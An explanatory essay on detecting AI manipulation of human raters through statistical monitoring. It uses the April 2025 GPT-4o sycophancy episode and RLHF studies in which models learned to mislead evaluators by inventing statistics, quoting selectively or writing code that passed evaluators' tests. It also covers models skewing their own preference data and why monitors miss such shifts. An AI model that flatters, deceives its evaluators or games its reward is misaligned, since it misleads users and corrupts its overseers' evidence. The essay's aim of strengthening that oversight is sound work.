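# Monitoring AI Evaluators for Manipulation: Statistical Power, Sequential Testing and False Alarms

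## What a monitor of AI evaluators must detect, and how it can be wrong

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, called evaluators or raters, to judge what those systems produce. Evaluators approve or reject answers, pick the better of two replies, or score a reply against a list of criteria. Their judgments influence both the training of a model and the decision to release it. Manipulation here means influence by an AI system that moves an evaluator's judgment away from what full information and careful thought would support. The influence does not have to be intentional. For example, a model manipulates evaluators if training gives it a confident style that leads hurried readers to approve its wrong answers.

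A monitor for manipulation pools many judgments across raters, items and time, and tests whether their pattern has shifted. Several of the cases below come from medicine because monitoring has a longer record there. Hospitals chart the outcomes of operations, and health agencies watch for harm from vaccines.

### Who evaluates AI systems, and where the judgments go

Paid raters do much of the work. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Certain OpenAI projects had more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays reporting by 404 Media.

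Other evaluators are specialists. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles Alice Chiao, who once taught emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbots' medical answers. She is one of tens of thousands of experts who work with Mercor, a firm that manages such grading for AI companies. Ordinary users are also evaluators when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply.

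The judgments reach the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. The reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses. If people tend to approve flawed answers that are long or assertive, training will favor long and assertive answers whether or not they are flawed.

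Human judgments are also used to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two such checks. Internal experts spend time with each new model and form an impression of how it behaves, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". The company then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions in live use) and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. An influence that made evaluators too generous could therefore distort both a model's training and the evidence for releasing it.

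### Why evaluators may not report manipulation

Evaluators who know that a system misled them will usually have corrected their judgments already. Asking them whether they were misled is therefore unlikely to reveal the judgments that are still wrong, though it would be the easiest way to monitor them.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI assistant is consistently wrong. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that had been instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student. Students who weren't told the correct answers along the way adopted the assistant's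 answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 89% if it had been wrong in all four.

Students' own reports were somewhat better than their behavior. When asked afterwards how often the assistant had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and gave 4.0 to both the always-wrong assistant and the one that was right half the time. In a separate experiment, students learned the correct answer after every conversation and could tell that the bad assistant was often wrong. But they could not tell that it had been instructed to mislead, and rated that explanation about as likely (5.9) as the assistant having made errors (5.7).

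These were students taking advice, and a professional rater whose job is to find fault may be warier. The fifth question was also the one each student felt least sure about, which made persuasion easy. Jones and colleagues later used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence instead. The assistant's success fell by about half, but students who got no feedback still followed the always-wrong assistant at least as often as the always-right one (48% against 38%, a difference that chance could explain). Working evaluators mostly get no feedback either, because a company that already had the correct answer would have little reason to pay for their judgment.

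Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that raters missed 91% of secret swaps of their stated preference. Wu also cites older evidence that people have poor access to the causes of their own choices. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings, and subjects preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and the subjects explained their choice by differences in quality that did not exist. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few outputs themselves are no better placed, because whatever misleads a rater can mislead them as well.

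So the evidence has to come from the judgments. A single judgment provides almost no evidence, because honest evaluators often make mistakes. In one part of the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before any RLHF. One more such approval would be unsurprising, but a rate of 46% over several thousand wrong answers would be evidence that the error rate had risen.

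### Approval, agreement and the false-approval rate

Before testing for a shift, the monitor's designers must choose what to measure. Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators accept, which companies already collect. Agreement is the share of judgments that match a trusted label, a verdict from a more reliable source such as a panel of readers without a time limit or a full set of automatic tests for a program. The false-approval rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right.

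In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Evaluators approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The developers then release one of two successors. The first gets 75 questions right, and evaluators approve right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The second also gets 50 right, like the old model, but it argues better, and evaluators approve 60% of its wrong answers.

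| | Right answers | Approval | Agreement with trusted labels | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 of 100 | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| More accurate successor | 75 of 100 | 70% | 75% | 40% |
| More persuasive successor | 50 of 100 | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Approval rises by the same ten points in both cases, so someone who tracked only approval couldn't tell the persuasive model from the accurate one. In an actual experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs, and approval by human evaluators rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

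Agreement does separate the two successors, but it rose for the accurate model even though the evaluators had not changed. They are better at recognizing right answers than wrong ones, and there were now more right answers. That increase could mask a small loss of judgment. The false-approval rate does not depend on the proportion of right answers, so it is the most direct of the measurements for detecting such a loss.

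It is also the most expensive, because somebody has to establish which answers are wrong, and only those answers count. If a model errs 5% of the time, 2,000 judgments yield about 100 usable ones. It also misses manipulation that leads an evaluator to reject right answers. And for some tasks a trusted label hardly exists. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, whereas a DeepMind team asked raters about violations of specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. An expert panel can settle whether a reply broke a rule about financial advice, but it is much less clear what would make a crowdworker's own sense of "helpful" mistaken.

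### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor can raise an alarm when nothing relevant has changed (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is a real shift (a missed detection). Both errors happen because the counts vary by chance.

If the evaluators' true long-run rate of false approvals is the 41% baseline, batches of 100 new judgments of wrong answers will contain 41 false approvals on average. Few batches will contain exactly 41, just as 100 coin tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this random variation, is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. About 95 in 100 batches would contain between 32 and 50 false approvals even if the evaluators had not changed.

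If the monitor raises an alarm at 50 or more false approvals, an unchanged rate of 41% will cause a false alarm in about 4% of batches. The significance level is the false-alarm probability that a test's designers agree to accept, and it is usually 5%, so this threshold is within it. Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a shift of a stated size when the shift is real. If the true rate has risen to 51%, the monitor will raise an alarm in about 62% of batches and miss the shift in the other 38%. If the rate has risen to 46%, the power is only about 24%.

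Moving the threshold does not help much. Raising it to 55 false approvals cuts false alarms to about 3 in 1,000, but it also reduces the power to detect a rise to 51% to about 24%. Collecting more data helps more. With 10,000 judgments, the standard error shrinks to about half a percentage point, so a rise from 41% to 46%, which no single judgment could reveal, lies ten standard errors above the baseline. This calculation assumes that the judgments are independent, which is optimistic when the same few raters supply many of them.

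When a monitor has low statistical power, the absence of an alarm is hard to interpret. In the first conversation of their first experiment, Jones and colleagues found that the assistant won over 81% of students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 61% when it argued for a falsehood. The 20-point gap was not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 times in 100. When they pooled the data with a second experiment, the rates were 84% and 57%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2 times in 1,000. Someone who read only the first experiment might have concluded that the truth of the assistant's position made no difference to how often it persuaded students.

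The probability that an alarm is true (the positive predictive value) depends partly on how common manipulation is, so most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low.

### Detecting a shift and attributing it

An alarm that is not due to chance shows only that the judgments changed. An AI system may have manipulated someone, but there are also many mundane explanations.

The items may have become harder to judge. This can happen just because the model improved, since a more accurate model no longer makes the obvious mistakes and its remaining errors are the ones evaluators find difficult. Wen and colleagues partly guarded against this by computing the false-approval rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

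The raters or their working conditions may have changed. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that raters' culture and experience can lead to drastically different preferences, so a company that recruits in a new country may see a shift on the first day. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor under the pseudonym Victoria recalls that a client sharply cut the time for each task while the project's workforce tripled. This is one person's account, but a monitor on that project would have faced new raters and hurried raters at the same time. Fatigue would look much the same in the data, and new instructions might too. Wu cites research in which small changes of wording or display shifted raters' preferences.

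Careless rating can resemble manipulation. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. Another contractor, whom International Business Times quotes from the same reporting, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. A rater who approves and rejects at random accepts half of all wrong answers, so if one rater in three began to do so, a false-approval rate of 41% would rise to 44% without any persuasion.

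Collecting more judgments makes it more certain that a shift occurred, but does not show which of these causes produced it. Researchers can distinguish between the causes by controlling how they collect the data. Jones and colleagues first compared students who received feedback with students who did not, but they had tested the two groups at different times and worried that the groups might differ in motivation or attitudes to AI. They therefore repeated the comparison with students randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The result held, which made a difference between groups a much less plausible explanation. Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and checked that the evaluators spent about as much time on both.

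A monitor on a live project seldom has such control. The model, raters, items and instructions may all change in the same month, and the records needed to separate their effects are often sparse. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings, at first gave only the average score of five annotators. From that average alone, a monitor could not tell whether all five raters had become more lenient or one had been replaced by a more generous rater. The data set has since added the individual scores. However, according to an analysis the same paper cites, major developers after 2022 virtually stopped reporting who their annotators are or how they train them. An outsider who found a shift in such a company's ratings could not check even the simplest rival explanation, that different people were doing the rating.

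## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good ratings and an unmeasured shift

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them even when this was untrue or bad for them. The updated model flattered its users, and OpenAI reported that it also validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, including a trial in which users liked it.

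### From training to rollback

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which score responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites another explanation from Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

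For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. The reporters write that engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

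The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disliked HH. A member said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers found the model "slightly off", but says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. This is hard to reconcile with what three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI could not check the complaint against a measurement, because none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. It trusted its good metrics over the subjective warning, and later called this the wrong decision.

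OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the system message to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI responded within two days, but the shift may have started earlier. The company restored GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. They cite a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. If the shift began with GG, it went on for about a month before the company acted, and the rollback undid only the latest part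 of it.

### What an A/B test compares

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares how the two groups behave. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference too large to be chance very probably comes from the version. The test measures only differences between the two versions, and only on the outcomes that the company records. If OpenAI compared HH with GG, the version then in use, any flattery common to both would not have shown up in the results.

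OpenAI has not published how many users were in its test, but approval ratings would not have been a safeguard against flattery with any number of users. Suppose users approve 70% of the old version's responses, each user rates one response, and the company raises an alarm if approval of the new version is significantly lower at the 5% level. The table shows the probability of an alarm.

| Users per version | Approval stays at 70% | Approval falls to 68% | Approval rises to 72% |
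|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 92% | about 1 in a million |

A test with more users is more likely to detect a real fall in approval, but less likely to raise an alarm when approval rises. If the new version gains its two points by flattery, a larger test only makes the company more confident that the new version is better.

A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, would detect the rise in approval. That helps only if someone is willing to treat higher approval as a possible problem, and a more accurate model would also raise approval. The difficulty extends beyond GPT-4o, since a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations the researchers had flagged.

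Whether users come back each day is just as ambiguous. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users' return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to", but people also come back to a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A brief test can miss such changes, because flattery that pleases someone in the first week may annoy or harm them by the tenth.

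A much smaller test could have detected the shift if it had measured sycophancy itself. Suppose reviewers read 500 randomly chosen responses from each version without knowing which version produced them. If 5% of the old version's responses were sycophantic and 10% of the new version's were, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the increase about 91% of the time. The reviewers would need a definition of sycophancy that they could apply consistently. Some of them might also be susceptible to flattery, though the flattery they read would be aimed at someone else.

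### Turning expert unease into a test

OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that its metrics missed, but the company had no rule for how much their unease should count. Counting flags could provide one. Suppose that ten testers try each update and answer yes or no to whether anything about the model's behavior seems wrong. Suppose also that, on past evidence, each tester flags an ordinary update 10% of the time. If the testers judge independently, the probability of exactly k flags on an ordinary update is C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k testers from ten. The probability of four or more flags is one minus the probabilities of zero, one, two and three:

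1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057) ≈ 0.013

An ordinary update would therefore draw four or more flags about 1.3% of the time and three or more about 7% of the time, so four is the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms under 5%. Testers would not have to name the fault. That would have mattered in April 2025, when some testers were worried about tone and style rather than sycophancy specifically.

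The test's power depends on how often testers flag a bad update. If each tester has a 40% chance of flagging a sycophantic update, at least four out of ten will flag it about 62% of the time. With twenty testers and a threshold of six flags, power rises to about 87%, and the false alarm rate stays near 1%.

The 10% figure has to be estimated from flags on past updates, and there may be few of those. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Ten testers judging each update would have given 50 verdicts. If five of those were flags, the observed rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. At a true rate of 20%, an ordinary update would draw four or more flags about 12% of the time, giving many more false alarms than the test's designers intended. Testers could also judge candidates that the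 company never released, which would add data, though some of those candidates may have been unusually bad.

The testers' judgments may also not be independent. If the ten testers worked in five pairs and each pair always agreed, four flags would require only two pairs to object, which would happen in about 8% of ordinary updates. A shared Slack channel could have a similar effect, because one person's complaint primes the others to notice the same thing. The simplest remedy is for testers to record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

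We can't tell from this whether such a test would have stopped the April update, because OpenAI wrote only that "some" testers were uneasy. Four uneasy testers out of ten would be much stronger evidence than four out of a hundred.

### Whether OpenAI should have held the update back

In a weblog post on OpenAI's account, Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. But a company that let any tester veto an update could end up blocking most ordinary updates. If ten independent testers each flagged an ordinary update 10% of the time, about 65% of ordinary updates would draw at least one flag. Blocking them would have delayed real improvements, including the gains in math, science and coding that OpenAI was unwilling to give up even during the rollback.

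Users may also object when a company takes away a personality they like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after protests, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts. Many users complained that GPT-5 did not behave socially like the model they had become attached to, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment to a model does not show that it is good for them, but a company can also make a mistake by ignoring what they like.

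OpenAI could also have postponed the launch while it investigated the testers' complaint. Reading several hundred responses for sycophancy takes days, and the company already had reason to look for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behavior to avoid, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The testers' unease was too weak to justify abandoning the update, but it justified a short delay to measure what they had noticed. A flattering model could have produced the favorable A/B results, so they were no reason to skip that step.

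### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

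The sycophancy evaluations appeared within months, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, which is the kind of measurement the April test lacked. Compared with GPT-4o, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less prevalent among paid users. The card gives only these relative changes and no sample size, so readers cannot judge how common sycophancy had been or how precise the estimates are. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have improved more on whatever that score captures than on sycophancy in general.

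When OpenAI later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it publicly announced the change, which it called subtle, and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the announcement. OpenAI had not announced the April GPT-4o update in advance and had no such test to cite.

Other harms still went unmeasured at launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default model of August 15, 2025, with an update of October 3. OpenAI created new tests with the October update, including one for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). People had therefore been using the August model for weeks before those tests existed. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI's standard review before deployment included tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania.

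A test in the standard review can still miss a regression if its power is low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did somewhat worse than an earlier one on emotional reliance in simulated long conversations, but that the regressions were not statistically significant. That is less reassuring if the test used few responses. With 200 independent responses from each model, a test at the 5% level would miss a doubling of violations from 3% to 6% about 70% of the time.

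Some behavior tests can now stop a deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees may use it. OpenAI introduced them as part of tighter controls on a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are evidence that the company will block a deployment because of a model's behavior, but not specifically because of flattery or tone.

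Outside researchers have also found improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, cites a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found progress in the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less likely to support possibly delusional beliefs or lead users to rely on it too heavily.

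OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

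## Training that made evaluators approve more wrong answers: how many judgments reveal a shift

No one could tell from the ratings OpenAI collected in April 2025 whether users had become worse at recognizing bad answers. Wen and colleagues had measured this kind of effect in 2024, on tasks where every answer had a trusted label. They trained models on imperfect feedback and compared how many wrong answers people approved before and after the training. The rise was large enough to detect with about 100 judgments per model, but detecting a rise of a few percentage points would take thousands.

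### Two tasks and three reward signals

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a data set of long passages that average about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established which answer was right. The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS data set. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run it on known inputs and check the outputs.

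Wen and colleagues trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, in three setups with different rewards. In one reading setup, the reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments for the same task. In the other, it had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. In the programming setup, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest unit tests. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts, which was 0.63.

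Wen and colleagues hired 45 evaluators for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. That left 35 freelancers for reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students for programming. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each data set. Evaluators had 3 minutes per reading question, far too little to read the whole passage, and 10 minutes per program. They stated their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

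| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any setup, but they became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics or quoting the passage selectively. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8% of the tests in the data set.

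Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading setups and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced these results alone. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness, the false-approval rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the increase.

### A dispute over how the models were trained

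Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that mistakes in the training code may explain much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. A model could therefore earn reward by being persuasive even when it could not find the right answer. The model in training received only a short excerpt of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the excerpts with the full passages, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the excerpts did not contain enough information to settle the answer.

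Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They think the published effects are "likely significantly inflated", but they reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. For programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect.

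In their reply to the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. They also say they never prompted or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people.

The critique gives reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce an effect this large, especially when the model has enough information to learn the right answer. But evaluators who could consult the passage still approved far more wrong answers, whatever had made the model persuasive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shift of 20 points or more can happen, though it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

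### Deriving the number of judgments

Let p1 be the false-approval rate before a change in the model and p2 the rate afterwards. Suppose that a monitor collects n judgments of wrong answers in each period. Both measured rates vary by chance, so the difference between them has a standard error of

√([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

A test at the 5% significance level that looks for a change in either direction raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. The true difference must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving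 for n gives

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For a rise from 41% to 46%, this is 7.84 × (0.2419 + 0.2484) / 0.0025, or about 1,540 judgments before the change and as many after it. The table gives the number for other rises from 41%, and the working time for both groups at 3 minutes per judgment.

| Rise in the false-approval rate | Judgments of wrong answers per group | Evaluators' time |
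|---|---|---|
| 24.1 points | 64 | 6 hours |
| 10 points | 390 | 39 hours |
| 5 points | 1,540 | 154 hours |
| 2 points | 9,550 | 955 hours |
| 1 point | 38,100 | 3,810 hours |

The required number of judgments is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a 1-point rise therefore takes about 25 times as many judgments as detecting a 5-point rise, or 38,100 per group compared with 1,540. The whole study by Wen and colleagues took 150 hours of human work, about as long as it would take to detect a single 5-point shift at their pace for the reading task.

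A monitor with a long, stable history needs fewer new judgments. If the 41% baseline were known almost exactly, only the new rate would vary by chance, and about 765 new judgments would be enough to detect a 5-point rise. The monitor needs more if the judgments are not independent or if nobody knows when the shift began.

### What about 100 wrong answers can reveal

Wen and colleagues chose 200 questions, half that the models from before and after training both got right and half that both got wrong. They added 50 that only one model got right, then reweighted the verdicts so that approval and error rates would reflect the ordinary mix of questions. The false-approval rate is based on the roughly 100 questions in each setup that both models got wrong.

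With 100 independent judgments per model, the 95% confidence interval for the 24.1-point rise runs from about 11 to 38 points. The rise is very unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Wen and colleagues also measured two baselines for the reading task, 41.0% and 46.7%, using the same pre-RLHF model in two setups. The questions differed somewhat, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

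A study with 100 judgments per group can reliably detect only rises of about 19 points or more. It would miss a true rise of 10 points about 70% of the time. When it did detect that rise, it would overstate it, because the measured difference has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. Small studies that report a significant shift therefore tend to exaggerate its size, even when the experiment has no faults. This is a reason to design a monitor to detect shifts smaller than the published ones.

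### Trusted labels and the answers that are hardest to check

Two groups of 1,540 judgments require 3,080 wrong answers. To find that many, the monitor's operators must label about 15,400 answers if the model errs 20% of the time, or about 61,600 if it errs 5% of the time.

QuALITY and APPS came with the labels. A company that asks people to judge a research proposal or the security of a large program has no such answer key, and a panel of experts may disagree or miss a flaw. Manipulation also matters most in these cases, because evaluators who cannot check an answer have to rely on how convincing it sounds. A monitor that works only where labels are readily available may find no shift on easy questions while evaluators are misled on difficult ones.

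Labeling mistakes also make a shift harder to detect. Suppose that 10% of the answers labeled wrong are actually right, and that evaluators approve 80% of right answers before and after the change. A true rise from 41% to 46% would then appear as a rise from 44.9% to 49.4%, and detecting it would take about 1,930 judgments per group instead of 1,540.

The damage is worse if the model persuades the people who create the labels. They would mark its most convincing wrong answers as right, so the false-approval rate would exclude those answers. The measured rate could even fall as the model became more persuasive. A sensible precaution is to have labelers decide the correct answer before they read the model's argument, as QuALITY in effect did.

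### Models that influence their own preference data

Training can also go wrong even when evaluators judge well. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied models whose better responses also contain some unwanted feature. The preference data record which response the evaluator preferred but not why, so if the better responses also promote a brand, the reward model may learn to favor the brand.

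Hahm and colleagues deliberately built this pattern into a model. For prompts containing the phrase "can you", the model produced either good responses that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that did not. When people compared pairs of its responses, they preferred one with the keyword over one without it in 36.05% of pairs, and one without it over one with it in 1.31%. Most of the remaining pairs would have had the keyword in both responses or in neither. After training on preferences from an AI judge, the share of responses with the keyword rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%. When two responses had similar content, the judge chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it did not favor the keyword itself.

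Comparing the features of preferred and rejected responses would reveal this problem, but the false-approval rate would not, because the evaluators were right to prefer the better responses. In 50 pairs like those in the human survey, about 18 would have the keyword only in the preferred response and perhaps one would have it only in the rejected response, which is far too lopsided to be chance. It is hard to know which feature to look for, since Hahm and colleagues got similar results with sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and Nike, and statements in favor of the model's own preservation.

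Small effects can matter. Even when responses with the unwanted feature were only slightly better than the others, picking the highest-scoring of 16 raised the feature's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. In another test, a reward model became biased when just 5% of its training pairs linked the keyword to quality. It is still unknown whether such a link arises in ordinary training, as Hahm and colleagues acknowledge.

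Examining the model directly has not solved the problem either. Hahm and colleagues looked for two clusters among a model's responses, but their detector had a false positive rate of 56%. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned through RLHF to mislead evaluators.

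### Which shifts are plausible now

Current models are much more capable than the ones Wen and colleagues trained, and they are effective persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in discussions of British policy issues. Relative to a neutral chat, the AI systems moved people's agreement by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, and elite debaters moved it by 8.3. The AI's advantage appeared to come from writing more text, as it disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

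These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas many evaluators only read a finished answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a static message, a difference of 2.94 points. This implies that the static message had an effect of about 7 points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading gives evaluation little protection, because an evaluator's verdict enters the data within minutes.

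Opinions about policy are also an imperfect guide to how people judge answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 points, but their effects on attitudes did not predict their effects on behavior. Choices can shift much more when people have little reason to prefer one option. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book in the least persuasive condition, close to the 20% expected from random choice, compared with 61.1% in the most persuasive condition.

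Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied a task closer to evaluation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high school graduates to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems too hard for the participants to solve. The published figures imply that participants approved about 54% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an explanation defending it, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. With 25 people per condition judging four wrong answers each, differences this small could easily be chance. Confirming a rise from 54% to 58% would take about 2,400 judgments per group.

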